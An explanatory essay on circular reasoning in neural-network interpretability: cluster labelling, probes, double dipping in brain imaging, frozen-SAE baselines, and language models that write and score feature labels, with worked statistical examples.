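
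### Clusters and labels that support each other

Shea writes that this choice of vehicles is "only vindicated in the light of the useful content attributions that it allows". That sounds circular, because the labels used to justify the clusters come from the clusters themselves.

Whether it is circular depends on what "useful" means. For Shea, a label is useful if it helps explain how the network handles inputs outside its training set. Suppose the network with the cage-size output was not trained on any wild mice, and when given one, it puts the mouse in the first cluster and recommends a small cage. The cluster explains why the network treats the mouse like a hamster, and the label explains why a small cage is the right recommendation, since both animals are small.

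An explanation of this kind would fail if the network got new inputs wrong, if it got them right without putting them in the existing clusters, or if the new members of a cluster shared no relevant property with the old ones. Shea also cites work in which networks whose activations formed no clusters failed on new inputs. The general claim that clusters are vehicles is therefore not circular, because evidence could count against it.

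Interpretation risks becoming circular when an analyst uses labels to decide the boundaries between clusters. Shea recommends doing this when refining clusters to take account of the next layer. The analyst should consider the likely contents and prefer a division that gives each cluster a fairly simple content. In the animal example, hierarchical clustering put cat with hamster and dog with goldfish before joining all four. An analyst who can't think what dogs share with goldfish might prefer the larger cluster because "pets" is a good label for it. The readable label then can't count as evidence that the network groups animals in a way people would recognise.

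Some philosophers have held that neural networks show that human thought contains nothing like our everyday concepts. Shea points out in reply that the clusters researchers have found tend to match familiar categories, such as vowels and consonants. Shea also acknowledges that the match could arise because researchers looked only for familiar categories, and calls for studies of more networks to test that possibility.

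Neuroscientists face a similar problem. According to *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that researchers can't identify the brain's vehicles without first assigning them content, because they search for neural signals that vary with something they have already chosen, such as a feature of the stimulus. The reply agrees that researchers have to look for such a variable.

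Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct division. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and a network might likewise have several good descriptions for different purposes. On this view, it isn't a failure when SAEs of different sizes find broader or narrower features, and an analyst may choose between two clusters and four according to the purpose. But Williams and colleagues have in mind purposes like predicting and controlling what a network does, and a division can serve those badly even if its labels read well.

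### Three criteria for representation

Harding makes these demands more precise. For a set of activations to represent a property, they should carry information about it, the network should use that information to perform a task, and it should be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from widely shared views in philosophy and regards them as parts of a theory of representation, not a complete definition. Because the researcher specifies the task, any claim about what a network represents is relative to that task.

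To test for information, a researcher trains a probe. If it succeeds, the activations and the property share *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activation h. A yes-or-no property that holds for half of the animals has an uncertainty of 1 bit. To keep the calculation simple, suppose we know only which cluster each animal is in. The information this gives about each property, in bits, is:

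| Property | Eight animals | With the horse and the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Small | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless | 1.00 | 0.61 |

For the second column, we assume that the horse joined the second cluster and the mouse joined the first. With eight animals, the three properties meet the criterion equally well. With ten, size meets it best, but the clusters still carry some information about the other two, as we would expect when pets tend to be small and harmless.

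The criterion of use requires an intervention. The researcher changes an activation so that it carries less information about one property and the same information about every other property. The network should then do worse in a way that reflects the lost information. For example, a model completing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move toward 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also be worse for the task, but it would not show that the model had been using information about the subject's number.

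Harding describes this as an ideal that real experiments only approximate. Repeatedly deleting the directions that a probe relies on, as in the study of BERT's grammar, can fall short because the same directions may also carry information about other properties. Researchers also can't check every other property, so they have to list the ones they want to hold constant, and the network may be using one that isn't on the list.

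We couldn't run the test with only our eight animals, because a probe for "pet" and a probe for "small" would train on identical labels. They would be the same probe, so no intervention could affect one without affecting the other. Replacing the cat's activation with the lion's would change the animal's size, tameness and danger together. Adding the horse and the mouse would at least give the two probes different labels. If two properties always occur together in a network's training data, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

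The third criterion helps distinguish an error by the model from a wrong label applied by the researcher. In Harding's example, a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to indicate a noun, while leaving its other information unchanged, should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

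Someone who defends the "pets" interpretation can make a similar prediction about the wild mouse. If the first cluster represents pets, the network has misclassified the mouse as a pet, and moving the mouse's activation from (1.4, 3.9) to (8.6, 3.9) should correct the error. The network should then be less likely to continue a sentence about a wild mouse with a trip to the vet. If the cluster represents small animals, the network classified the mouse correctly, and the same move should make it more likely to write that the mouse is too big to fit under the door.

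## When the interpretation of a cluster is circular

An annotator who has labelled the first cluster "pets" could check the label by rereading the list instead of moving the mouse's activation. Cat, dog, hamster and goldfish are all pets, but the annotator chose the label to fit those four animals, so this check was certain to succeed.

An interpretation of a cluster is circular if the check meant to confirm it reuses what produced it, and so could not have counted against it. This happens when an analyst tests whether two clusters differ in the same numbers that the algorithm used to separate them, or when an annotator judges a label on the examples that suggested it. It also happens when researchers adjust the layer, the number of clusters or the random seed until the clusters match familiar categories, then report the match as a finding.

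### Testing clusters on the numbers that formed them

If we draw 100 numbers at random from a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they form a single group. We can still split them into two clusters, with the lowest 50 in one and the highest 50 in the other. K-means would do roughly the same if set to produce two clusters. Values from this curve lie on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, from its centre, so the clusters have means of about −0.8 and 0.8. The standard deviation within each cluster is √(1 − 2/π), or about 0.60.

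A t-test divides the difference between two means by the typical size of a difference due to chance:

t = [0.80 − (−0.80)] / [0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)] ≈ 13

Researchers usually treat a t beyond about 2 as evidence of a real difference. If we had split the numbers by tossing a coin, t would be that large only about 5% of the time. Here it is 13 because we sorted the numbers before comparing them. More data would make the problem worse, because t grows with the square root of the sample size and reaches about 42 for 1,000 numbers. The eight animals, which do have a wide gap between the two groups, give a t of only about 22 on their first number. A large t therefore doesn't show that there were two groups to begin with.

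Testing new points does not solve the problem, because we assign each point to a cluster using the same number that we then test. Suppose we draw another 100 numbers and assign each to a cluster by which side of the old dividing line it falls on. The numbers above the line again average about 0.8, those below it average about −0.8, and t is again about 13. Held-out examples work for a probe because their labels come from outside the activations. For example, people know that a dog is a pet without looking at the network.

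Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* with 2,000 simulated datasets that contained no real groups. They clustered part of each dataset and assigned the remaining points to clusters based on their nearest neighbours. An ordinary test on those points still found differences between clusters far too often.

Something similar can happen with a network's activations. After annotating their BERT clusters, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign words in new sentences to these clusters, which gave nearly a million labelled examples. They then looked for the smallest set of neurons (single numbers in BERT's activations) that could identify a concept. A cluster of Muslim names needed 19 neurons, while the category "person" from an existing dataset needed 74. The narrower category may be easier to identify, but its labels also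 came from clusters of BERT's activations, which made them easier to predict from BERT's neurons. Holding out a tenth of the examples, as the researchers did, doesn't remove that advantage.

It helps to test something that played no part in the clustering. Suppose each of the 100 points has a second number unrelated to the first. If we split the points by the first number and compare the second, t will stay within 2 of zero about 95% of the time, so a larger value would be informative. But if the two numbers have a correlation of 0.5, t will be about 4 even though there is still only one group. Numbers within an activation are often correlated, so leaving a few out of the clustering isn't enough. A difference in something outside the network, such as which newspaper a text came from, would at least show that the clusters carry information about it.

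Gao and colleagues propose a corrected test for when an analyst has only the data used to form the clusters. It compares the observed difference between two clusters only with differences that would have led the algorithm to the same two clusters. To find these differences, the test moves the clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centres and calculates the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters.

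For our 100 numbers, the gap between the 50th and the 51st is typically about 0.025. If we slide the halves together by more than that, they overlap, and a split at the middle gives different clusters. The distance between the means must therefore be at least 1.57 to produce these clusters, and the actual distance is about 1.60. When chance alone produces a distance of at least 1.57, that distance would be 1.60 or more about 37% of the time, so the corrected test gives no evidence of two groups.

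Gao and colleagues also tried the corrected test on 600 immune cells, all of one type. They divided the cells into three clusters with Ward's rule, which Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT. With an ordinary test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters. With the corrected test, the probabilities were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the sample contained three real cell types, the corrected test easily detected all the differences.

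The corrected test can miss real differences. In measurements of penguins, it did not detect a difference in three pairs of clusters that contained different species. It also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with a known spread, but researchers usually have to estimate that spread. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the approach to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to one measurement at a time. Even a correct result would show only that two clusters have different averages, not what either represents.

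### Double dipping in brain imaging

This problem has been widespread in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the term *double dipping* for selecting part of a dataset and then analysing that part with the same data. This distorts the results unless they would be independent of the selection when there is no real effect. They checked all 134 functional MRI studies of brain activity that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, or 42%, and couldn't tell in another 20. They do not conclude that all these studies were wrong, because some distortions would be small or would not affect the main claim.

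In one demonstration, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each one was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the recordings to select the points in one brain region whose activity differed between conditions. After making this selection, they split the recordings, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement more than 90% of the time. It did about equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

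They then repeated the analysis without using the test recordings for selection. With random numbers, accuracy fell to chance. With the real data, accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still better than chance, but accuracy for the kind of judgement fell to chance. The original analysis had exaggerated a real effect and produced a false one from noise, and its results gave no way to tell which was which. A researcher who selects the neurons or SAE features that best separate two kinds of text should likewise set the test texts aside before selecting.

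*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a case closer to clustering. Researchers find that a treatment has not changed the average activity of some neurons, so they divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons appear to have become more active. But neurons that were unusually quiet by chance tend to be more active when measured again, so this pattern would appear even if the treatment did nothing.

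### Judging a label on the examples that suggested it

Researchers usually label a neuron or an SAE feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined how those inputs change with the dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, the strongest examples for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer were about the meanings of particular songs, so "song meanings" would have been a reasonable label. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest examples began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

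The researchers repeated this with 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions in activation space. Two annotators looked at each set of ten top sentences and noted any pattern they saw. They also looked at 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences, without knowing which sets these were.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
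| Strongest for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators agreed on patterns far more often for top sentences than for random ones, so the patterns were not purely imaginary. But random directions produced patterns as well as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. At least one annotator saw a pattern in just over half of the sets of random sentences. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set of sentences.

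Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four text collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The far end of almost any direction therefore contains a group of similar sentences, but a different group in each collection.

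The choice of new examples therefore matters. An annotator who tested "song meanings" on more Quora questions might well have confirmed it, even though the neuron's strongest examples in novels had nothing to do with songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. They also found some directions that were consistent across datasets. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common words they examined, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose.

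### Finding the intruder

People can judge a group of words without being told what it is supposed to mean. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) developed such a test for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They took the five most probable words in a topic, added an intruder that was unlikely in that topic but common in another, and asked people to pick the word that didn't belong. If the original five have something obvious in common, people should find the intruder. Otherwise, they will mostly guess and be right about one time in six.

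People who take this test can disagree with the model about which words belong together. One topic consisted mostly of words about politics but also contained "taxis", and seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" instead of the intruder. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) contrasts the intruder test with the simpler method of asking people to rate a topic, usually on a three-point scale. A generous rater can find some theme in almost any list, but finding the intruder requires a theme clear enough to exclude a particular word.

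Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The correlated topic model was generally the best at predicting the words in unseen documents, but people had the most trouble finding intruder words in its topics. This may be partly due to the test, because the model looks for related topics, and an intruder from a related topic would be hard to spot. Still, the result means that an analyst can't use a good statistical fit as evidence that groups are meaningful to readers, or use meaningful groups as evidence of a good fit.

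In the animal example, most people shown "cat, dog, hamster, goldfish, lion" would pick the lion. They could pick it because it isn't a pet, because it is large or because it is dangerous, so the intruder test doesn't determine which label is right. The test also measures what people can recognise, and a network might still use a group that makes no sense to them.

The intruder test is still used, but *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) reports that researchers tend to prefer automated measures, partly because human judgements are expensive. The paper adds a task for measuring how distinct people find different topics, which the intruder test doesn't do directly.

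### Choosing the analysis that gives familiar results

BERT has 12 layers, so an analyst who tries five different cluster counts on each has 60 results to choose from. Suppose each result has a 5% chance of impressively matching some familiar category by accident. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one such match would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Neighbouring layers give similar clusters, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still well above 5%. Readers who see only the best result can't allow for how many were tried.

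Selection can be unintentional. Michael and colleagues compared trial subclasses with human annotations when they set the penalties for their probe, which may partly explain why the final subclasses matched those annotations. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this problem when they chose 1,000 clusters for BERT. Two standard methods for setting the number gave unreliable results, so they chose a number that would avoid both very large clusters and many tiny ones, regardless of whether people could understand the clusters.

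However, they defined a concept as "a group of words that are meaningful", and counted a cluster as one only if annotators could say what connected its words. They acknowledge that BERT may use relations that people can't understand, but this definition excludes them. The annotators did reject 36 of the 279 clusters, and their agreement was reasonable, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 87% they accepted is therefore a real result, but it measures how many clusters people can name, not how many BERT uses.

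Checking that clusters are meaningful also doesn't determine how many there should be. The annotators considered merging 187 of the clusters with their neighbours in the tree, and judged that 142 would still make sense. For instance, American rock bands and British rock bands are both sensible groups, and so are rock bands in general. An analyst could cut the tree at either level and report mostly meaningful clusters.

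Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with standard linguistic categories. They counted a match if 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag, and 30% of clusters matched a part of speech. When they merged the tags into nine broader ones, the share rose to 50%, which they took as a sign that BERT had learned coarser parts of speech. But merging tags can never lower the share, because if 90% of a cluster's words are singular nouns, at least 90% are nouns. If all the tags were merged into one, every cluster would match. The rise would be evidence about BERT only if it were larger than the rise for arbitrary clusters of the same sizes.

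*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) examines whether clusters reflect the properties of a network's representations. It reports that 87% of final-layer clusters from BERT matched a part of speech. Dalvi and colleagues found 30%, so the share probably depends heavily on the analyst's choices. The clusters that didn't match were also interpretable, because they combined related meanings, such as "Swedish" and "Sweden". If a cluster counts as genuine whether or not it matches a part of speech, comparing it with parts of speech can't test whether it is genuine.

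A match with familiar categories can also be true but uninformative. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that many studies of brain networks inadvertently use circular reasoning to present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. Rubinov recommends building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing whether a proposed discovery goes beyond it. For word clusters, Finch and Chater's counts of neighbouring words could serve as a benchmark, and since those counts alone separate nouns from verbs, finding the same separation in BERT adds little to what we already know.

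### Predicting clusters from a fixed vocabulary

An analyst who fixes the list of concepts before looking at the clusters has less freedom to find a flattering match. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) does this for image networks. An ordinary probe predicts a concept from an activation. A reverse probe takes all the concept labels for an image, such as objects, scenes, materials and textures, and predicts which k-means cluster the image's activation belongs to.

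The score estimates the mutual information between clusters and concepts, which is how much knowing an image's labels reduces the uncertainty about its cluster. Laina and colleagues train the reverse probe on some images and estimate the remaining uncertainty on others. Held-out images are useful because the probe's inputs are the concept labels, not the activations that determined the clusters. If the clusters are unrelated to the listed concepts, the score will be close to zero.

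Reverse probing can also detect combinations of concepts. Suppose a network puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four separate clusters, arranged so that no straight line divides red from blue. A linear probe for colour would do no better than chance, but a reverse probe would succeed because an image's colour and shape together determine its cluster.

The number of clusters must stay fixed when comparing scores because the information increases with it. Two equally large clusters can provide at most 1 bit, while 1,000 can provide almost 10. An analyst who added clusters until the score looked impressive would be selecting the result again. The fixed list also has the same limitation as ordinary probes. A low score may mean that the clusters are arbitrary, or only that the list lacks the right concepts. In *ConceptX* (2022), people interpret the clusters, and automatic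 matching to known linguistic categories only saves them from annotating familiar concepts again.

### Starting from the concepts we have

An interpretation can use familiar concepts without being circular. Annotators can describe a cluster only with concepts they already have, and they must put even a concept that surprises them into familiar words. If this alone made an interpretation circular, every interpretation would be circular, including those in the rest of science.

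The philosopher Hasok Chang has examined a similar problem in the history of thermometers. To check whether a thermometer is accurate, we need to know the temperature, but we need an accurate thermometer to measure it. People began with their sense of touch, and trusted early instruments because they mostly agreed with it. The instruments then corrected touch. For example, if someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels warm to the cold hand and cool to the hot one, while a thermometer gives a single reading. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage relies on the one before and can also correct it.

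Interpretation can likewise start from familiar concepts without being determined by them. Linguists generally treat numbers as one part of speech, but BERT's clusters separated percentages from sums of money. A researcher can adopt this finer distinction and look for it in other texts. Evidence can also correct a researcher's label for a feature. French translations showed that a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" tracked an English phrase rather than the topic.

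Philosophers of science distinguish discovery from justification. How someone came up with a hypothesis doesn't affect whether it is true, so an annotator can legitimately get the label "pets" from reading the cluster or from any other source. But this doesn't justify citing the same reading as evidence that the label is correct.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow researchers to explore one part of their data freely if they confirm the result on another part. They add that researchers must not use any of the second part to start another round of exploration, which limits how far iteration can go with a fixed dataset. If a label fails confirmation and researchers change it to fit, they need fresh examples to test the new label. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also cite Kant's remark that science makes nature answer specific questions, and argue that circular analysis goes too far by imposing the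 answers as well. On this view, choosing the concepts is harmless as long as the data can still contradict the researcher's interpretation.

Whether a circle is harmless or vicious therefore depends on whether the check could have failed. This is a matter of degree, and we can express it as a ratio:

P(the check succeeds if the claim is true) / P(the check succeeds if the claim is false)

If the ratio is 1, success is not evidence. Rereading the four pets has a ratio of 1, because the label would fit them whatever the network represents. The same observation can also be strong evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those for random sentences. If we use these figures as estimates, the ratio is about 1 for the claim that neurons are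 special units of meaning, which requires a comparison with random directions. It is nearly 6 for the claim that a neuron's top sentences within one collection have something in common, which requires a comparison with random sentences.

The annotator who labeled the first cluster "pets" after reading it has done nothing wrong so far. Suppose the annotator now predicts that the horse will join that cluster, and it joins the other one. The circularity was harmless if the annotator gives up the label, or changes it and tests the new one on other animals. But if the annotator changes it to "indoor pets" and counts the horse as a further success, no animal could have counted against the interpretation.

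## Using one learned model to interpret another

The annotator who changed "pets" to "indoor pets" was a person reading a list of four animals. Nobody can read the lists for an SAE with tens of thousands of features, so researchers have one language model write the labels and the same model or another check them. Someone who reads that a feature "responds to pets" is therefore relying on at least two learned models besides the one under study, the SAE and the model that wrote the label, and either could have added something that isn't in the network.

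Heap and colleagues kept the tools the same and replaced the network with a random one. Researchers can instead keep the network and change the tool to find out what the tool contributes.

### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose underlying features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. Both settings matched the data, but nobody knows the right values for a real network. The researchers measured recovery by looking for a learned direction close to each original one.

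When every planted feature was equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the planted features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a match above 0.8 similarity. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues argue that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active features allows fewer other ways of rebuilding the activations.

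In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the planted features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common. An SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well partly because, under the formula used to set the frequencies, the most common 7% of features account for about half of all feature occurrences.

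These results are consistent with the theorem that a sparse list of directions is unique, because the theorem applies to exact reconstructions and these SAEs left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. The planted features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, a BatchTopK SAE with 100 active features explained 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a planted direction and its closest match was only 0.49. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

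### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Real activations come without a list of correct features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. To find out whether those measures would expose a bad SAE, Korznikov and colleagues built some that could learn only in part. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary ones with three handicapped versions:

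- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, though the encoder still learns when to activate the feature.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. It can turn by about 37 degrees at most.

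The researchers computed the auto-interpretability score for 200 features, using 100 passages for each. They also used sparse probing, which tests how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. Chance performance is 0.5 on both measures.

The third measure tests interventions. The researchers take the activation for "Paris", replace some of its feature values with those for "Tokyo", and let the model continue. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The causal editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

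These are the results for BatchTopK:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The auto-interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both figures). With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7. This resembles the BERT result, in which annotators agreed on patterns in the top sentences for random directions.

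Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, reporting baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline came this close to the trained SAEs on both tasks. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well, because there were only three training runs per SAE.

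The editing results from the other two layers are also hard to interpret. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at changing the first fact and succeed completely at preserving the others. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on these layers, barely better than making no edit, so the baselines could come close to them without editing successfully.

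### Whether the soft-frozen autoencoder still learns

The soft-frozen SAE came closest to the trained one overall, but it is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that for any given direction, the chance that some unit can turn far enough to match it exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a unit doesn't need an exact match to be useful. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, while a unit that turns 37 degrees toward a chosen direction can reach about 0.6. Since the encoder can also learn freely, such an SAE could have learned a good deal about the network.

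Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. When directions had to keep a similarity of 0.95 with their starting values, a unit could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a chosen direction. Variance explained fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68, within the normal variation between training runs. This partly answers the objection. But fixing the directions completely lowered the editing score to about 0.56. Most of the drop came from removing the last small amount of freedom, so small learned adjustments seem to matter a lot for editing.

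In sparse probing, by contrast, SAEs with completely fixed directions did about as well as soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. An analyst who reports that one SAE feature predicts a profession therefore also needs to report how well the best feature of a frozen SAE predicts it.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of SAEs, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design. An SAE whose directions hardly moved during training is nearly as likely to get a high label score as an ordinary SAE, so a high score is weak evidence that the network itself uses those directions.

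### Labels written and scored by language models

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues introduced a method that uses a language model to explain single neurons, and other researchers extended it to SAE features. The model that writes the label for each neuron or feature is called the explainer. In the study by Cunningham and colleagues, the scorer had to predict how strongly each feature would respond.

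Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues used scores that require only simple classifications. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies two of them. In *detection*, the scorer reads a mixture of passages and uses the label to decide which ones activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the kind of test that Heap and colleagues used, the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked.

Suppose a feature responds to the names of pets, but the explainer labels it "life at home". In a detection test, the scorer might still correctly accept "my hamster escaped again", because hamsters live in homes. Fuzzing is more likely to reveal the error, because a scorer using that label has little reason to prefer a mark on "hamster" to one on "again".

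Both tests would do little to show that the label "animals" is too broad. The passages that don't activate the feature are a random sample, and few of them will mention a wild animal such as a wolf. Suppose one in a hundred does. With 50 pet passages and 50 random ones, a perfect scorer would get 100% right using the label "pets" and 99.5% on average using "animals". To separate the two labels, someone has to think of including passages about wild animals.

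Kim and colleagues describe automatic labelling as a self-referential loop, because language models both write the explanations and evaluate them, with little human oversight. Their system uses Llama 3.1 70B both as its scorer and as one of its explainers. They acknowledge that a model may favour its own work but argue that classification tasks reduce this bias.

The process is not completely circular, because the feature's real activations determine the right answers, so a label can't score well on its wording alone. But the explainer and the scorer may have learned the same associations from similar text. If both associate "life at home" with hamsters, that label can score well for a feature that responds to hamsters. A person who relied on the label would then wrongly expect the feature to respond to a sentence about washing dishes.

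### The same sentence in another script

A label can also fit the examples that the explainer and scorer saw but fail on others. Karne (2026) writes in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* that earlier evaluations, including one by Jing Huang and colleagues in 2023, had shown that automatic explanations can be vague or inaccurate, but had tested labels in only one language. Karne used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text between the two by fixed rules without losing anything, so the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

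Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, and looked for SAE features in the language model Gemma-3-27B that were active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. Such features probably respond to meaning, because the two versions differ in everything else. Karne kept the features whose automatic labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", and counted how often they were inactive for other versions of the same sentence:

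| Version | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the reworded English. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script, although the two texts differ only in their letters. Karne suggests that the labels describe how features behave in the languages and scripts most common in training data. Serbian is rare on the web compared with English or Russian, and its Cyrillic form is probably rarer than its Latin one.

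The comparison with English and Russian exaggerates the gap, because Karne selected features that were active in those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that responded only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss.

Karne then read 60 of the missed sentences. The label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active for the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not for the Serbian Cyrillic version. The sentence was not about emergency preparedness, so this miss was not a failure to detect that concept. Many of the misses are therefore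 evidence that the label was already inaccurate in English, rather than that the feature loses the concept in Serbian. Karne did this check alone, knowing which script each feature had missed.

The main figures are based on labels written by Claude Sonnet. With labels from Gemini Flash Lite, a weaker model, misses on Cyrillic text were 1.36 times as common as misses on Latin text. The two models often gave the same feature nearly identical labels, neither of which mentioned the script.

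### What agreement between explainers is worth

When nobody knows the right label, agreement between several explainers is a natural substitute. Kim and colleagues borrow the idea from qualitative research, in which several people categorise the same interviews separately and then compare their results. Their system, DECODE, collects labels for each feature from Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It splits the labels into phrases, clusters phrases with similar meanings, and gives a high score when all three explainers contribute to the same clusters. (This clustering relies on another language model's measure of similarity, so it adds one more learned model to the chain.)

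Agreement between explainers is better evidence that a label is correct when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three explainers mislabels 20% of features. If their errors are independent, all three mislabel 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of features, and they may still give different wrong labels. If they always make the same errors, all three mislabel the same 20%, so the second and third add no information.

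Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose 10% of features mislead every explainer, and each explainer makes the rest of its errors independently. All three are then wrong on the same 10.1% of features, almost 13 times the rate if all their errors were independent.

Language models may share errors because they are trained on much of the same text and are often given the same kind of examples for a feature. If those examples are nearly all English, every explainer will miss what the feature does in Serbian. Kim and colleagues recognise that agreement may reflect shared biases, and add detection, fuzzing and a third score as a check. However, one of the three explainers is also the scorer for detection and fuzzing. The third score has no scorer, but it still uses a language model to measure how similar a label is in meaning to the examples.

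### Bringing people back in

DECODE is meant to help people check automatic labels. In its case study, three researchers with interpretability experience examined the 16,384 features of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and sorted them into five categories. One category was for features that were well explained. Two were for features where the explainers had missed a pattern, either in wording or in context. The last two were for faults in the SAE, where a feature responded to unrelated passages ("noisy activation") or two features divided one concept arbitrarily.

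In one such pair, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while the other responded only to "state". The second feature's label mentioned "state" and was accurate. A researcher noticed the problem only by reading the two features' examples side by side, which scoring a single label doesn't involve.

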